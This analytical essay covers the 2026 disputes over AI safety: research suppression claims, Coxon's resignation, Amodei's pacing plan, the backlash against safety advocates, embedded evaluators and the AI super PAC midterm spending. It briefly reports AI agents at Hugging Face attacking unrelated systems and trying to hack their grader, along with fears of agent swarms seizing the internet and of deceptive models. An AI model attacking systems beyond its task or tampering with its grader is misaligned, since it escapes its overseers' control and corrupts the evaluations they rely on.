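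Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, answered in an internal memo that he did not object to discussing hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems, because it puts AI into the world and people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". In public, the company denied suppressing research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes spokesperson Rob Friedlander as saying that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since it hired Chatterji, and that the work covers disruption as well as benefits.

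None of the accounts identifies a finding that OpenAI refused to publish, so the allegation is hard to check. The sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may remember it unfavourably. Still, Brundage had openly made a similar complaint a year earlier, and Kwon's memo does little to rebut Cunningham. A rule that researchers should present problems together with solutions could delay a paper on mass unemployment indefinitely if nobody has a solution.

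Friedlander's reply is also compatible with the complaint, since a team can publish more papers and still avoid certain conclusions. But OpenAI did not stop its chief economist from signing a public warning about large-scale job displacement, which is evidence against a general ban on the subject. It is weaker evidence that the company would allow specific results, because a company can more easily accept a warning about what AI "could" do than a finding that its product is eliminating jobs now.

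Anthropic has a different incentive. Amodei has warned repeatedly that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says that it publishes data even when the story is negative. But a negative story about jobs supports Amodei's warnings, so publishing one is weak evidence of independence. Stronger evidence would be a paper from Anthropic showing that his forecasts were too high, or one from OpenAI showing that people had lost their jobs because of ChatGPT.

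### What the access is worth

An economist inside an AI company can see which tasks customers hand over to AI, how often the models fail and what new versions can do before the public has them. This gives them a real advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do next year. The important records for counting lost jobs are payrolls, tax returns and companies' decisions to reorganise, which AI companies don't hold for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson's lab gets its figures from ADP, a payroll firm, and follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations without needing an AI company's permission.

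Governments could go further by asking employers which tasks they have automated and linking the answers to employment records. Companies could also give university researchers access to anonymous usage data under contracts that give the company no veto over publication. This would let other economists check results produced by a company's own staff, though researchers who want more data later would still have a reason to soften their criticism.

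Before he joined Anthropic, Jones ended his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would be expensive for Anthropic. If he published a detailed case for it while on leave there, that would be good evidence that the company lets its economists publish conclusions that go against its interests.

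## The September 2026 calls to slow AI and the campaign against them

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). Self-improving superintelligence would be AI that is far more capable than people and designs its own successors. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and on 14 September President Trump called the danger a hoax.

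Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wanted a pause in development. His most alarming claim was that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before 2030. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with that description. Hubinger could confirm that people inside the company hold this belief, but not that it is correct.

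Talk of superhuman systems might benefit employees who hold shares by raising their company's valuation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so a higher valuation would earn him nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar worries and now leads an advocacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation.

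### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

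His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

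Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of its competitors, and he said parts of the second step would need government support because they were "legally challenging". He combined the third step with tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

This was less than Coxon had asked for. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Researchers would have learned little about such dangers from more time with those models. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra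 year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

In practice, Amodei was asking for more time to prevent catastrophes. He named serious economic disruption as one of AI's risks, but none of his three steps deals with it directly. They also leave out discrimination and harm to children.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker proposal and would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

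According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. Amodei was also arguing for chip restrictions, which gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to distrust his offer.

### Trump, the Pentagon and effective altruism

In his first response, on 13 September, Trump labelled calls for regulation "treasonous" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The next day he wrote on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026), and rejected the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World".

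He gave some reasons in other posts that day. He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also considers a hoax, and suggested that the people behind them were working against American interests. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He did not respond to Amodei's evidence about the Hugging Face incident or AI that helps to build AI.

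Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, offered a milder interpretation on 15 September, saying that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Someone could reject that ten-year prediction and still think the risk serious enough for a law.

Trump has a financial interest too. His 2026 disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. A slowdown in AI could lower the value of those shares. This does not refute his view, just as Anthropic's planned share sale does not refute Amodei's.

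In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports other attacks on the movement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

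Effective altruists supplied early money and staff for work on extinction risk, and many of them work at the leading AI companies. An official who wants Republicans to distrust AI regulation can easily attack the movement's politics instead of discussing what AI agents did at Hugging Face. In a 2024 survey on the movement's forum, 70% of respondents described themselves as left-leaning, 75% were white and their average age was 32. Some effective altruists have also argued for open borders.

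The attacks do not appear to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, far too many for the fear to be confined to one movement. The poll cannot show whether the attacks backfired, because voters were also hearing about Coxon, Amodei and the hacking incidents.

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a document that took some of the warnings seriously. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the heads of six companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to:

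- monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking
- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the accord's main subjects. The administration had mocked fears of an AI takeover, but it accepted, on paper, several of the controls that people with those fears wanted, though not a legal duty to use them.

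### Ten thousand posts and a "safety blob"

Criticism of Coxon and his allies grew quickly on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving it. Johnston founded the Midas Project, the campaigning nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the model-testing nonprofit METR, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine existed before Coxon resigned but spiked immediately afterwards. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay prompted the attacks on METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

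Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC; Innovation Council Action, another industry-affiliated political group; Alliance for the Future, which does not name its donors; and Andreessen Horowitz. The White House and the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House, also took part. But some heavy posters, including the health commentator Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

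This is good evidence that people with money at stake helped to spread the attacks, but weak evidence of a single coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for attacks and then checked who had made them, so he cannot tell from his sample what share of all criticism came from the industry. We would also expect a spike if thousands of people had reacted separately to a post with over 100 million views. To show coordination, he would need evidence of shared instructions, payments for posts or many accounts using the same wording at once. It would also help to collect posts by safety advocates from the same weeks and count how many of those advocates work for groups with a stake in the debate. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too.

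Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made the opposite case four days before his appeared. It describes a system in which companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry and argues that people who once fought disinformation on social media are moving into AI safety.

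Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's Facebook account, such as a seven-day delay on posts, expert review, or a short quiz for readers who wanted to see content that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee that advised on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Critics of online moderation have cause to worry about who decides how a chatbot handles disputed political views, because those decisions influence what millions of people read.

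But Ovadya's views on Facebook have little to do with whether an AI agent can break into a computer system. The foundation objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact is a reason to doubt a particular test result. Federal funding is also weak evidence of partisanship against Trump, since his administration now runs the federal government.

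The foundation's best point is that some investors in AI companies also support the organisations that assess those companies. Dustin Moskovitz, for instance, invested in Anthropic and pays for much of the work on AI risk. The same point applies to Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and helps fund political groups that oppose regulating them. Johnston and the foundation both found real connections between organisations, but neither shows that a donor or company directs the whole network. Even if one did, readers would still have to judge the arguments.

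### Do companies gain from their own warnings?

Trump assumed that strict regulation would ruin the AI companies, but many of their other critics think the companies expect to benefit from their warnings. The Associated Press asked analysts and former insiders about the possible benefits, and identified influence before the November elections and money from investors. Anthropic had already confidentially filed a draft of the paperwork required to sell shares to the public.

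Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors, chipmakers and business partners, which would make it harder for smaller competitors to grow. He described the result as a wall around the top companies, "using the safety as the reason".

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that the companies had turned the conversation back to extinction and away from militaries' current use of AI systems to kill people. The Associated Press named surveillance, uncontrolled hacking and the environmental effects of data centres as other subjects the companies would prefer to avoid.

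Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, called these theories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) and gave three replies.

Alexander began with experts who don't work for the companies. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Alexander also pointed to people who gave up money to speak out, including Coxon and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not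 worried.

The survey is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because researchers may overrate the importance of their own field. Many academics also hope to work for the companies one day, so unaffiliated researchers are not always independent.

Alexander next replied that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. The adviser later said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

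This history makes it very hard to believe that Amodei made up his concern to sell shares in 2026. But sincerity does not rule out capture, because one person can be both what Bruce Yandle called a Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. Amodei's essay also makes a commercial argument, that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The company that is ahead could keep its lead if all the leading companies slowed down together.

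Finally, Alexander argued that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. The events of September give him some support. The companies' warnings about their own products angered the president and gave legislators a reason to restrict them. A chief executive who says that his industry's agents might soon take over the internet could also easily frighten cautious customers. Still, a warning that is risky for the industry can help the company with the best reputation for safety.

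The claim that companies invented the danger is wrong. Their warnings may plausibly also serve as advertising, but none of these accounts shows that a warning raised a company's value. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against Shoker's complaint as a claim about public opinion, but it still applies to legislators, because Amodei's plan would use their limited time on catastrophe.

The claim about capture is the strongest, because it does not require anyone to be lying. A company can believe that its models are dangerous and still want to choose its own inspectors. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly told people to believe the companies about the danger but not to trust them. She called for strict regulation that also holds them accountable for harm they have already done.

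### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But his version is voluntary. Unless a law or contract prevents it, an AI company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at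 work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. One source said talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic published its terms a week later.

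Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The table compares Anthropic's three levels of access with the agreement between OpenAI and Apollo.

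| Arrangement | Evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level | SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second level | None announced in October | More internal information | Findings without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
| Anthropic, third level | METR | Nearly what an employee sees, but no customer data, legally protected material or model architecture | The same as at the second level |
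| OpenAI pilot | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus conversations with staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential details, and staff remarks need its confirmation or independent proof |

METR's terms are much better than those of a company-controlled review. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks or incidents, and can redact only narrow categories of information that the two sides agreed on in advance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic may also show METR details of a model's architecture after an internal review, if the question is important enough. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

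The terms for Apollo are tighter. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team that managers ignored an alarm during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, whereas Amodei had proposed ongoing access.

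Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR appears to meet that standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it takes no money from AI companies and gets its funding from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if one company stopped cooperating.

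Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to jointly developing new safeguards. Faculty's staff may be honest, but their parent company has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's experience supports her. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

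METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted, which shows how a company can soften a report without having a veto.

Conrad Stosz, the former CAISI head who now works for Transluce, told the Associated Press that the term "embedded evaluators" was ambiguous. He doubted whether such evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Two months later Transluce accepted a place in OpenAI's programme, so it now has to manage the problem he described. Stosz also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which is drafting standards for such work. Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that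 AI companies, unlike restaurants, banks and airlines, have no common inspection standards.

The White House accord names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop best practices in regular meetings. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A law could go further by having a public body assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no single company could punish a critical evaluator by hiring another.

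### Slowing down by agreement

Kokotajlo feared that the companies' new willingness to talk would prevent stronger action. He told the Associated Press that it was "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will". On this view, Coxon's resignation made voters and legislators ready for binding rules, and the companies then offered evaluators and an accord instead.

The results so far fit his description fairly well. By early December there was a voluntary accord and several teams of evaluators, but no new federal law. The companies were one obstacle, but Trump had also rejected regulation before anyone drafted the accord. In an open letter, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, said that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with hacking skills and to keep a register of serious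 incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. LeCun, who did not sign, considers the recent incidents engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Someone could agree with him and still want the register, because engineers in other fields learn from accidents too.

In November, Amodei moved closer to what Kokotajlo wanted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. A binding speed limit would restrict Anthropic too, which is hard to explain as mere public relations. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

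On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to safety-minded researchers to resign rather than wait for such a law. Amodei's November essay contains an argument for the opposite choice. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. His evidence is his own observation of the hiring market, but if he is right, cautious researchers can improve the whole industry by choosing their employer carefully.

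Public and internal pressure have each worked at least once. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, far more attention than an objection in a meeting would have drawn. But employees who stayed at OpenAI had complained about its support for a bill to limit developers' liability, and the company withdrew that support soon afterwards. If everyone who would object followed Bengio's advice, no one inside the company would be left to make the next such complaint.

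On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. From a subscriber's point of view, an agreement to delay better models would mean paying the same price for a worse product.

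Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers need evidence that the companies made an agreement. They may cite OpenAI, whose representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing development. A shared limit on progress would be open to this kind of suit, while Anthropic's decision to admit METR is much safer legally because each company can do that alone.

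Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share test results and incident reports but not launch dates. Guidance would not protect companies that privately agreed to hold back their models. A law requiring companies to slow down would avoid that problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

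## Rival AI political funds in the 2026 US midterm elections

In 2026, two networks of political funds spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to Congress, which would have to pass any law that forced AI companies to slow down. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts strict rules of its own. Most of the known money on both sides comes from people and companies that profit from AI.

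The two rival funds' policies are closer than their advertising suggests. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

### Donors and legal vehicles

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | Leading the Future; Think Big (for Democrats); American Mission (for Republicans) | Public First; Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats); Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
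| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the 501(c)(4); Dario Amodei, $1 million to a super PAC |
| Total announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift |
| Donors kept private | Any who gave to Build American AI | Those behind about $15 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs by June |

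Leading the Future started in August 2025, modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. In The Argument's view, Fairshake's victories that year made other candidates hesitate to propose rules for cryptocurrency. Public First, led by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started a few months after Leading the Future.

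Much of Leading the Future's announced money seems never to have arrived. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but in late June a Politico report, reposted by Encode, put the sum at more than $75 million. The network went on to spend at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left, which also totals about $75 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman planned to give a second $25 million but withdrew after employees objected, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

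In February, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million to promote transparency rules, chip export controls, a federal framework, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks (Anthropic, 2026). Many newspapers assumed that the money would pay for election advertising, and for two months Public First appeared to be a well-funded rival to Leading the Future. In April, Anthropic told the newsletter Transformer that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* says the company disclosed this only after a reporter asked about the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

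When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it stated the limit openly and extended it to state and local elections (Anthropic, 2026). Its money can still help the network's election work indirectly. A 501(c)(4) may not make election campaigning its primary activity, which usually means that campaigning must account for less than half of its spending. Each dollar that Anthropic gives for public education therefore allows the group to spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It did not ask them to vote for him, so it may not have counted as political activity.

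Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding was about a quarter in June and at most 40% after its second gift, in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the share at half of $80 million, but it compares gifts through July with a total from June. Six people at Anthropic, including Amodei, had also given about $3.2 million directly to the super PACs by late June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile based on election filings.

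The sources of most of the money that the nonprofit passed to its super PACs are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* counted at least $5.5 million of this money by April, and the group sent nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy in the next quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). If Public First Action respected the limit, none of this money came from Anthropic. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other rivals gave to the group, but voters cannot check who they were or how much they gave, even though the group's first demand of AI companies is transparency.

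Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs but reveals less about what it buys. Its super PAC American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to one new Delaware company, and its super PAC Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to another, for services from advertising to consulting. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that these payments hid the real suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network has called its tactics legal and that the commission had too few members to rule on the complaint.

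### OpenAI's link to Leading the Future

Reporters often treated Leading the Future as OpenAI's own fund. After three of its candidates won primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) predicted "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". OpenAI rejected that description in its statement of 1 June, saying it had never given to a super PAC or a candidate and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. It also said it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". OpenAI has no employee-funded political committee, whereas Anthropic set one up in April to give to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

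The statement did not mention that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, was one of several people who had advised on the network's creation. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffat. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked.

Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffat and Vlasto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane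 had no current involvement.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The Brockmans fund Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so their money could have reached Leamer's group even if both denials are true. This would explain the remark about funding but not the one about having a say. Outsiders can't settle this from public records because Build American AI does not publish its donors.

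The network's positions also moved towards OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety act soon after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act while spending millions to defeat the man who wrote it. The year before, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI may have influenced the change, or the consultants may have been responding to polls. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans, had long opposed state laws of this kind.

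OpenAI's statement also condemned astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, which the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. It did not say who had approved them. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto, the head of the network.

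Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the network's methods and several of its people to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign and to Targeted Victory, the Republican firm where Leamer once worked. Anyone can hire a firm, and paid influencers are common in advertising, but people who hear an influencer warn about China can't allow for the sponsor's interest unless they know there is a sponsor.

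### The campaign over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Think Big spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In the primary on 23 June, he came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

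Some totals for pro-Bores spending are higher because they include other groups. Three AI-focused funds spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Adding the $8 million spent against him gives the $27 million total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Another super PAC that supported him, DREAM NYC, had such close ties to his campaign that a watchdog raised concerns about illegal coordination.

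Bores's defeat does not by itself show that the $8 million of attacks caused it. He also received about twice as much help from AI money as Leading the Future spent against him, and his defeat does not show that this help cost him votes. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Voters saw the attacks and the praise in the same weeks, so a poll would have measured only their combined effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see each campaign's advertisements, or collect results from many such primaries.

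Even if the attacks worked, they did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

The network may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political money, said before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). If so, the message was unclear, because Leading the Future's spokespeople said almost nothing about the win, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Public First Action announced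 that it had raised $20 million in the ten days around the candidate's defeat (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

Industry spending may still have deterred some politicians. In his essay on the safety groups' tactics, Leicht writes that high-profile industry spending had led candidates to avoid commenting on AI altogether. Bores thinks the money instead raised the profile of the issue. Counting the AI bills that legislators introduced before and after June would be a better test than either man's impression.

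### Why the win rates mislead

Bloomberg counted 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%) as winners in November, with two races still undecided. It counted ten of Public First's 17 (59%). A fund can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races, a rate that owed much to backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Donations to favourites may still help the donor get access to members who didn't need the money.

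Leading the Future followed the same approach. In the spring it promised money to Republican front-runners endorsed by President Trump and to Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the federal preemption draft (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). One of the front-runners was Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma. Public First also supported Hern, spending about $808,000. Because both networks backed him, a victory for him is not evidence of which AI policy voters preferred.

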